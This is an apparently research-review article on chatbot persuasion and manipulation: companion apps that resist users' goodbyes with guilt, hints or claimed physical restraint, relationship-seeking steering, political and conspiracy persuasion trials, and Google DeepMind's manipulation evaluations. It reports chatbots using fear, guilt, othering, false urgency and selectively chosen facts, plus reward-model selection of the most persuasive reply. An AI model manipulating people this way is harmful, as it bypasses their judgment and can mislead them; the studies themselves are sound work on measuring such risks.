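| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed (seconds) | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at something the user would miss | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
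| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claim to need the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. According to the study's summary, engagement rose "by up to 14×", but that figure is for the number of messages. The longest average stay was about six times the neutral one, or 82 seconds more.

Some of the difference probably has little to do with emotion. In the neutral reply, the chatbot wished people a peaceful day and closed the conversation, whereas "I want to say one more thing" practically requires an answer. A reply that asked an unemotional question would have been a useful comparison. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving. About 43% were polite to the chatbot, including many whom it had claimed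 to hold by the arm.

### Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment

Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity statistically explained part of the effect of hinting that the user would miss something. Under every tactic, anger explained some of the extra messages and words but not the extra time, which would fit people sending short, irritated answers. Guilt and expected enjoyment explained none of the effects.

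This analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, so people who felt curious may have differed in other ways from those who did not. A follow-up with 1,160 people provides better support. The hint raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while expected enjoyment stayed at about 57. It worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation.

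So the messages that appealed to guilt did not seem to work by making people feel guilty. But participants had known Jessie for at most 15 minutes, and someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might feel much guiltier about leaving. The experiments also do not show whether the tactics bring people back the next day.

When an app claimed to need the user or described physical restraint, people became much more inclined to quit, to criticize the app publicly and to think that its maker deserved to be sued. The hint had none of these effects, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. If these intentions predict what customers do, complaints and cancellations will discourage companies from using the crudest tactics but not the hint, which was the most effective.

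### Grief when a companion changes

Users can also become upset when a company changes its chatbot. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which users found colder. De Freitas and other colleagues compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum.

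Many users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

The timing makes it very likely that the updates caused the rise in negative posts. It is less clear how many people were grieving. Angry customers post more after an unpopular change, so the share of negative posts can rise even if most users barely mind. De Freitas told Boles that the study measured language, not clinical symptoms, and that people who post on Reddit probably use the chatbot more than the average user does. Losing a paid feature or a useful tool would also upset people who had no bond with the chatbot.

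Some users did describe a bond. Huiqian Lai analyzed 1,482 posts from people campaigning to keep GPT-4o and found that some mourned it like a dead friend, according to The Decoder. OpenAI temporarily restored the model after the protests. In *“Death” of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) expect more such losses as laws on companion chatbots force companies to change or close their products. They found no platform that had deliberately designed an ending for its users.

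### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial to find out how chatbots affect ordinary users' social lives (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice).

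When time spent was held constant, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. The differences in loneliness were only 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale. People given personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also less dependent. These results do not support the simple view that a more humanlike or intimate chatbot makes people more attached.

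Holding usage time constant also weakens the comparison. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and those with text for 4.4, so the mode changed how long people talked. Two people who talked for the same time in different modes may therefore differ in other ways, even though the researchers assigned the modes at random.

The most widely repeated finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot at the end of the trial. But participants chose how long to talk. Although the analysis adjusted for how lonely they were at the start, a breakup in the second week could make someone both lonelier and keener to chat. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which covers the same trial, lists preregistered questions about mode and topic, not time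 spent.

Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused either change.

### Making a chatbot seek a relationship

A later trial in Britain changed the chatbot's behaviour more directly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a direction v in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. At each reply they replaced the activity h with

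h + λv,

where λ sets the dose. They made five versions, from cold and formal (λ = −1) to intensely friendly (λ = 1), and randomly assigned them to 2,028 adults, who talked to the model every weekday for four weeks. The table shows how the relationship-seeking versions compared with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0 to 100) | +7.4 |
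| How helpful it was (0 to 100) | No significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0 to 100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | No significant difference |
| Social health, including loneliness | No significant difference |

This is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can make people more attached to it. The comparison is with deliberately cold chatbots, so the effect relative to an ordinary assistant is probably smaller. As warmth increased, attachment peaked at a λ of about 0.5 and fell at 1. Kirk and colleagues put the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.28.

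The friendly versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, while sadness at parting grew. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern known from addiction. They classified 23% of participants as showing this pattern, and estimated that the friendly versions produced one additional case for every 23 users. Both figures are fragile, because sorting people by the direction of two noisy trends will put some in every group by chance. A behavioural check was also inconclusive. At the end of the study, 44% of participants spent extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, but the friendly versions did not get significantly more goodbyes overall than the cold ones.

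### Short relief and lasting loneliness

The friendly versions did improve people's mood right after a conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100 compared with the cold ones. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) also found brief benefits. People who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell in the control group, but people who had just used the chatbot were significantly less lonely than the controls on four of the seven days.

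Lasting relief seems harder to produce. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with nearly 300 new university students. Some texted a student they did not know, some talked to a supportive AI companion, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the companion did no better than the journal.

These results are compatible, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely someone is two weeks later. Long-term observational studies suggest that chatbot use may increase loneliness, but they cannot establish this. In one study reported by PsyPost, lonely people turned to chatbots more and later felt lonelier, though the researchers call this pattern exploratory. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of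 21 papers that also links chatbot use and loneliness in both directions.

### Attachment, addiction or neither

Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that the reviewers accepted that people form meaningful connections with these systems, but found that the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers instead described a wide spectrum of involvement.

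Part of the problem is measurement. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, identified eight studies of emotional dependence on AI, five of which used addiction frameworks even though they were examining attachment. Many questionnaires are adapted from older ones about smartphones or social media and may not distinguish a person who misses a chatbot's company from one who relies on it to write emails.

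Neuroscience News describes a study that found standard signs of addiction in chatbot users' self-reports, including damage to work or relationships and failed attempts to quit. Such reports can show that some people have serious trouble stopping, but not how common this is or whether the chatbot caused it.

The trials cannot settle whether the chatbots are addictive either. Feeling sad when a conversation ends is only one part of attachment, and addiction normally involves continued use despite harm. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged only 1.45 out of 5 for emotional dependence after the first week, and talked to the chatbot for about five minutes a day. Trials of such light use could easily miss an addiction that affects only a few heavy users.

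## Political persuasion by chatbots

Companion apps use emotional appeals to keep people talking, but chatbots that campaign for a policy or a candidate have changed people's minds most when they supplied a lot of factual claims. El and Zou's models did drift towards populist rhetoric, but simulated voters, not real people, judged their campaign statements.

### Eight ways to argue for a policy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which gathered 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions, such as lifting the two-child cap on benefits or letting police use live facial recognition. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which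 lasted nine minutes on average. The chatbot argued for the position without revealing that it was trying to persuade. A control group chatted about cats, office work or other harmless subjects.

On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points towards the chatbot's position, compared with the control group. Chance decided which of eight prompts the chatbot received. One simply told it to be as persuasive as possible. The others told it to:

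- supply facts and evidence
- tell stories about people's experiences
- appeal to the person's moral values
- listen at length before arguing (deep canvassing)
- show that other people agree
- argue like a professional debater
- mix all of these strategies.

The prompt for facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt was only 1.4 points better than the basic one. Prompts for moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

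The table shows how much other changes added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.3, not significant |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.6 |
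| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

Larger models were reliably more persuasive only among the open models the team had trained for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models, each developer's training seems to have mattered more than size. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points the team would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

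### Why personal information added so little

Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving the chatbot each person's initial rating and reasons, training models on personal data, and selecting replies based on details such as age, party and education. None of these methods increased persuasion by more than a point.

Tailoring helps only if different people respond differently to the same message, an assumption that *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes as disputed. Chatbots without personal data could still respond to what people told them during the conversation, so the 0.4 points measure the value of the extra information, not of all tailoring.

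Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear gain from interaction either, although the British experiments did find one. The British experiments had much larger samples, so they could detect a difference of three points that a smaller study might miss.

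### How a reward model picks the most persuasive reply

The reward model in these experiments learned from changes in people's stated opinions, a much closer measure of persuasion than clicks or hearts.

1. The team collected 56,283 persuasive conversations and cut each one off at several points.
2. A version of GPT-4o learned to predict, from each fragment, how far the person's attitude would have moved by the end. It also learned to predict the person's next message and their ratings of the conversation, which helped to keep it from memorizing the examples.
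3. In new conversations, the chatbot wrote 12 or 20 possible replies to each message.
4. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the winner.

As in Chai's system for prolonging conversations, the chatbot's own parameters stay the same.

With this method, a small open model that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less from it, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference. The team also trained models to imitate conversations in which people had changed their minds more than expected. This failed, perhaps because some of those people would probably have shifted anyway, so the models may have copied many conversations that had succeeded by luck.

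The reward model chose only among replies written under the same prompt, so it could pick a better set of facts or a better story but could not switch from facts to an appeal to fear. The experiment therefore does not show which kind of appeal the model would select most often if it could choose among all of them.

### More claims and more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in the conversations, and professional fact-checkers' counts agreed closely on a sample. Prompts that produced more claims persuaded more, with a correlation of 0.77 (plausible range 0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. But the team randomized only the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt for facts may also make a chatbot sound more expert. Adding one claim to an otherwise identical conversation might therefore have a smaller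 effect.

Overall, an automated check rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. The methods that increased persuasion tended to lower this figure:

- The prompt for facts cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of two studies.
- The reward model cut it by 2.2 percentage points in the open models.
- The newer GPT-4o made 12.5 percentage points fewer accurate claims than the older one.

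The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. Telling one model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Stronger evidence is that conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive once the team accounted for the total number of claims.

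The team also estimated that a campaign combining the best model, prompt and training could shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. These chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

### Voters in three countries

Policies are often unfamiliar, so people may have few opinions to defend. Persuading people to support a candidate in a national election should be harder. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025.

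Two months before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

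The effect may have been smaller because Americans had already heard a lot about Trump and Harris. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which voters were easier to persuade about less familiar candidates. The chatbots also shifted opponents' views more than supporters', according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, but supporters' views had less room to shift.

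The chatbots were mostly polite and relied on evidence. Discussing policy was more persuasive than discussing the candidates' personalities. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that when researchers stopped a chatbot from using facts, its persuasive effect fell by more than half.

The chatbots sometimes made inaccurate claims. Those that supported right-leaning candidates made more of them, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect did not depend on hiding the chatbot's purpose.

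### Conspiracy beliefs with the facts removed

Talking with a chatbot that presents evidence can reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. Psychologists have often argued that these theories meet emotional needs and therefore resist evidence, in which case facts should fail to change belief in them even if they change opinions on tax policy. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers described a conspiracy theory and their reasons for believing it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence, and their belief fell by about 20%.

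The same three researchers later removed possible causes one at a time to find out what had worked. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 people. The table shows the average fall in belief in the first experiment, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard, with facts and arguments | 10.9 |
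| Chatbot told to inform and not persuade | 11.6 |
| Short replies | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly weaker than the standard one. The other comparisons were too imprecise to rule out differences of up to six or seven points, so neither a neutral tone nor long replies are essential, though either may still help. In the second experiment, a full conversation reduced belief by 14.6 points, a single tailored message by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated topic by 1.4. If belief would also have fallen by 1.4 points without persuasion in the first experiment, the version without facts had only about a quarter of the standard version's effect.

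An automated analysis of the chatbots' opening messages found that the version without facts contained far more stories and metaphors, by 1.83 standard deviations. It also contained more appeals to empathy and to the harm done by conspiracy theories, by 0.58 standard deviations, but these differences did not make up for the missing evidence.

This experiment is good evidence that facts matter, but it is a poor test of emotion. The prompt removed arguments without asking for strong emotional appeals, and a chatbot that calls a theory false without giving reasons may seem evasive. It also measured what people believed but not how they responded emotionally to the stories.

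People's trust in a chatbot somewhat affects how well it persuades them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) used ChatGPT to correct misconceptions about economics and found that the chatbot was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. But deference to AI cannot explain most of chatbots' effect on conspiracy beliefs. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that, among people whose trust in AI was well below average, facts still reduced belief by 10.7 points more than an unrelated chat did.

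### Facts that mislead

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) extended the method to new conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same method could promote conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, they recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a theory and assigned each a chatbot that argued for or against it.

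A version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The standard version had about the same effect in both directions. Telling it to use only accurate information reduced the rise to 4.6 points and left the fall almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the chatbot ended up arguing against the theory. In others, it still increased belief by selecting true facts and leaving out context. When the chatbot corrected its false claims afterwards, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

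Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all increased belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

People respond to claims that sound factual, and they are poor at checking them during a conversation. Claims that are false or chosen to mislead can therefore manipulate people without provoking any strong feeling.

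### Emotional appeals and real petitions

A fair comparison of emotional and factual persuasion would have a chatbot try each, then measure what people felt, thought and did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on issues such as child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

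The second experiment compared eight strategies, each tested on about 1,000 people. In one, the chatbot tried to provoke empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and accounts of injustice. In another, it asked people to imagine regretting that they had done nothing. The table shows how much each strategy raised the share of people who signed, compared with a neutral conversation.

| Strategy | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
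|---|---|
| All strategies combined | 23.7 |
| Planning when and how to sign | 21.2 |
| Asking for increasingly firm commitments | 20.6 |
| Empathy and outrage; anticipated regret; appeals to identity; evidence that signing helps | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The three outcomes need separate answers.

- **Felt emotion.** Participants rated their reactions after the conversation. The strategies were broadly successful in producing the reactions they aimed for, which suggests that the emotional appeals did stir emotion.
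- **Attitudes.** Facts about the issue increased support for the petition most, so the emotional appeals did no better on this measure.
- **Behaviour.** Facts came last. The emotional appeals did at least as well, but with groups of this size, a gap of three or four points between two strategies could easily be chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the strategies that changed attitudes most were not those that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.18, but with only eight strategies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Their more informative finding is that attitudes moved mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did, who may have needed a push to act rather than more facts.

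In studies, human-written fear appeals such as health warnings generally have modest effects on attitudes and behaviour. They tend to work better when they also tell people what they can do about the danger. Fear and information can therefore strengthen each other, which is consistent with the combined strategy ranking first in the petition experiment.

*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) describes a different kind of experiment, which varied an argument's emotional wording but kept the argument the same. Language models added a vivid sentence to a fallacious argument or replaced some of its words with more loaded ones. Readers then reported the emotion they felt most strongly, or none. The emotional versions made people worse at detecting the fallacies. This is a change in judgment rather than attitude, but it is close to manipulation because the wording weakened people's scrutiny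 without giving them a better reason to accept the argument.

### Does emotion matter little?

The experiments support the claim that asking a chatbot for facts changes attitudes more than asking it for stories or moral appeals. For several reasons, they do not show that emotion matters little.

A simple model shows one of them. Suppose that adding facts to a message changes attitudes by f, and adding emotion changes them by m. Comparing a factual message without emotion to an emotional message without facts gives

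(baseline + f) − (baseline + m) = f − m.

A positive result means that facts add more than emotion does, but m could still be large. To estimate m, researchers would have to present the same facts in both calm and emotional wording.

The strategies also do not fully separate facts from emotion. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues prompted chatbots using the facts strategy to build a logical case without emotional appeals, and those using the storytelling strategy to include emotional details. But a statistic about children in poverty can anger or sadden a reader even when worded dryly. Participants rated whether they had enjoyed the conversation, learned from it and felt understood, but not whether it had frightened or angered them. Some of the effect credited to facts may have come from feelings the facts provoked.

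Chatbots may also be at a disadvantage with emotional appeals. People felt less awe and empathy when they believed that an AI had made a poem or painting, and they may similarly discount an AI's moving story. However, human campaigners cannot use their voice or face in written conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, top performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive than the experts. The study tested only written dialogue, so human skill at stirring emotion may still help in person. An earlier meta-analysis of 121 experiments, described in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found no difference between AI and human communicators in their effects on attitudes or behaviour.

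The choice of outcome also matters. These experiments mostly measured views on policies, candidates and factual claims, where evidence should be persuasive. Feelings towards a group of people may be easier to influence through emotion. When Piccardi and colleagues added hostile posts to people's feeds on X, readers became angrier and slightly colder towards the other party.

Finally, researchers paid the participants to take part. Outside a study, a campaign first has to get people's attention, and angry posts do well in feeds that rank by engagement. A frightening video might bring someone to a chatbot that then persuades them with facts. In an experiment that starts with a paid conversation, researchers would attribute the persuasion to the facts and miss the contribution of fear.

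These results suggest that current chatbots can change political attitudes without stirring strong emotions. It is uncertain how much more persuasive emotion could make them, especially when the goal is to get people to act. The results also do not show what happens when developers tell a model to manipulate people, which Google DeepMind has tested separately.

### How long the effects last

Part of the change in attitudes lasts at least a month. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Petrova reports that about a third of the shift in the election study remained about a month later. The original study of conspiracy beliefs still found an effect after two months. Changes in conspiracy beliefs may be more durable because someone who learns that their main evidence is wrong has a lasting reason to doubt the theory,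 whereas voters keep hearing from both sides.

Much less is known about behaviour. The petition signatures were real, but people signed just after the conversation, during a paid study, and signing took a minute or two. In the first petition experiment, participants also gave the sponsoring organization about £0.08 more of their bonus. Both are small commitments compared with giving up an evening to campaign.

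Other evidence relies on what people say they would do. After the 2024 conversations about conspiracy theories, participants said they were more likely to unfollow people who promoted such theories online, according to MIT Sloan. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked people to write social media posts, chatbots that argued against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Chatbots that argued for a theory raised that share by at most 9 points, which could be due to chance, although they had often changed private belief as much as the chatbots that argued against one. People may be more careful with doubtful claims when their reputation is at stake.

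The election study measured attitudes and voting intentions, so it does not show how many votes a chatbot would change. That would also depend on how many people choose to discuss politics with one. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best are also the ones people are least likely to have unless they are paid.

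## Google DeepMind's tests for harmful manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran on its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

Google DeepMind defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. On this definition, attempted manipulation is harmful even if it fails, because it shows no respect for the person's judgment. If it succeeds, the person may also end up worse off.

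The team therefore measured propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt. Efficacy is how much more often people change their beliefs or behaviour than a control group does. Efficacy includes changes that came from a good argument, so it does not measure manipulation alone.

### Policies, investments and supplements

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 and were then randomly assigned to one of three groups. The control group read six cards that favoured one side. The other two groups each chatted with a model that had a hidden goal. The second group's model was instructed not to deceive anyone, while the third group's was instructed to use manipulative cues. Each chat lasted at least five exchanges.

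- **Public policy.** People considered a national policy, such as a reform of farm subsidies in India. Afterwards they could agree to sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group.
- **Finance.** People divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on their choice.
- **Health.** People chose between two supplements, one of them stronger but with more side effects or unknowns. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial pack.

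The team had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

The table gives the percentage of people who changed their views or acted, calculated from the published counts. A view was "strengthened" if someone who began neutral or on the favoured side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale or, in finance, moved at least half of the remaining money. It was "reversed" if someone who began on the other side crossed the midpoint.

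| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: view reversed | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: view reversed | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
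| Health: view strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: view reversed | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Talking to the model changed more views on policy and finance than reading the cards did. The effects on behaviour were smaller, and were statistically significant only for the petition and the staked bonus.

Even the petition result is weaker evidence about behaviour than it seems. The team offered each person a petition that matched their final view, and counted signatures for the side that the model or the cards had favoured. If the model persuades more people, that side will get more signatures even if nobody becomes more willing to act. Assuming that people who began on the favoured side stayed there, this effect alone would raise the share from 34% to about 38%, most of the observed gain.

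Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Much of this contrast comes from how well the cards worked in each domain. When told to manipulate, the model strengthened 59% of views in health and 49% in finance, but the finance cards strengthened only 17%, so the model looked far better by comparison. The team suggests that the health cards worked well because they took the form of reviews by other users. Even the raw percentages are only roughly comparable, because moving money between funds is a different act from moving a slider.

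Results also differed between countries. People in India were more likely to commit to an action or give up money in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their views. This comparison pools people who read cards with people who talked to the model, so it doesn't show that AI manipulates people in some countries more easily.

For ethical reasons, nobody in these experiments could come to real harm. The fund the model promoted was chosen at random, so a person who followed its advice was as likely to end up in the safe fund as in the risky one. King (2026) cautions in DeepMind's summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

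### More cues, but not many more changed minds

To measure propensity, the team had a language model check every response in the policy experiments for eight cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- othering and maligning (blaming or disparaging a group of outsiders)
- making people doubt sources around them, such as the news
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
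- false urgency or scarcity.

The model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of responses when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal, without being told to use such cues. The most common were appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt.

Both percentages depend on a judge that is unreliable on borderline cases. It was right 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% on difficult ones that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. People found the task difficult too, and experts agreed with ordinary raters no more often than chance. The gap between the two versions of the model is large enough to trust, but the exact rates are unreliable.

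In the policy experiments, the version told to manipulate used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the version given only a goal, but changed people's views about as often. It persuaded 49% of opponents, while the goal-only version persuaded 46%. With roughly 500 opponents in each group, the true difference could range from about 3 points in favour of the goal-only version to nearly 10 points in favour of the other. How often a version used the cues was therefore a poor guide to how often it changed views, though the cues may have helped modestly.

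*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result among 233 people making financial and emotional decisions. Chatbots with a hidden objective moved people towards harmful options, and giving the chatbots explicit psychological strategies made little further difference.

DeepMind's health results are an exception. The version told to manipulate reversed 55% of opposing views, and the other version reversed 41%. The team did not measure cues in the health conversations, so the cause is unclear. Safety training may have made the less manipulative version dull on medical subjects. Participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the version told to manipulate.

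People did not seem to notice the manipulation much. In the policy experiments, they found both versions equally helpful (4.2 out of 5) and rated the manipulative one only slightly less balanced (3.5 compared with 3.7). The surveys had no question about whether anyone had felt afraid or guilty, so the study shows how often the model tried to provoke these emotions but not whether it succeeded.

### Why a cue can look weaker than it is

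The team also checked which cues were associated with changes in belief or behavior. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the model encouraged when the conversation contained appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it contained othering or doubt about outside sources. The team corrected these results after finding a mistake in how it had filtered the data.

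The results don't show that frightening people backfires. The model chose its cues in response to what people wrote, and it may have tried fear mainly on those who were already resisting. That alone could make fear look counterproductive. Suppose that 50 people are easy to persuade and 50 are stubborn, and that 80% of the first group and 20% of the second change their minds whatever the model does. The model uses fear on 10 of the easy ones and 40 of the stubborn ones.

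- With fear, 8 easy and 8 stubborn people change their minds, or 16 out of 50 (32%).
- Without fear, 32 easy and 2 stubborn people change their minds, or 34 out of 50 (68%).

Fear appears to halve the model's success, although it had no effect at all.

The positive correlations have the same problem. DeepMind randomized only the general instruction to manipulate, not the individual cues, so other factors could explain them. Some policies give a model an obvious group to blame, and people may also be easier to persuade about those policies. Longer conversations contain more cues and more arguments. The team also tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so a few could have arisen by chance.

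The list of eight is also incomplete because it omits false authority. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), a small study of 120 people, cues based on authority had the strongest and longest-lasting effects.

### Can a model predict whose mind will change?

A system that could predict a person's reaction could choose its words accordingly. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, using conversations with 1,035 people in Britain and the United States. Participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden incentive, either benign or harmful, such as selling risky investments. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

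The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were twice as high when the chatbot had a harmful incentive. Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other, though some of that must come from people placing the slider slightly differently the second time.

The team first tried four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, which produced nine scores. Eight had almost no correlation with how much people were swayed. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. This agrees with DeepMind's finding that the number of manipulative cues does little to predict whether they work.

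Four language models then read each full conversation and predicted the person's final rating. Their predicted changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real ones, so they partly tracked whose ratings would move more. GPT-4o did best, with an average error of 14.3 points, compared with 15.7 for predicting no change every time. The other three models had average errors of 15.6 to 16.6 points, about the same as predicting no change or slightly worse. Adding each person's age, income, personality and moral values helped one model a little and the others hardly at all.

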